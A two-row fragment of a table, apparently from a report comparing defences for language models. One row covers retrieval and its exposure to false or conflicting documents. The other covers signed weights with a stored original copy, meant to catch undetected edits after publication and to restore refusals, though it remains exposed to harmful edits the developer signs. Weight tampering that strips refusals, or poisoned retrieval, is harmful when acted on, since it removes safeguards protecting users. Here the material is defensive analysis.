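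| Retrieval | Text in the prompt | Absent from Wang and colleagues' comparison | Search and longer prompts | False or conflicting documents |
| Signatures and a copy of the original weights | Undetected changes after publication | Restoring the copy restores the original refusals | Loss of legitimate edits when restoring | Harmful edits that the developer signs |
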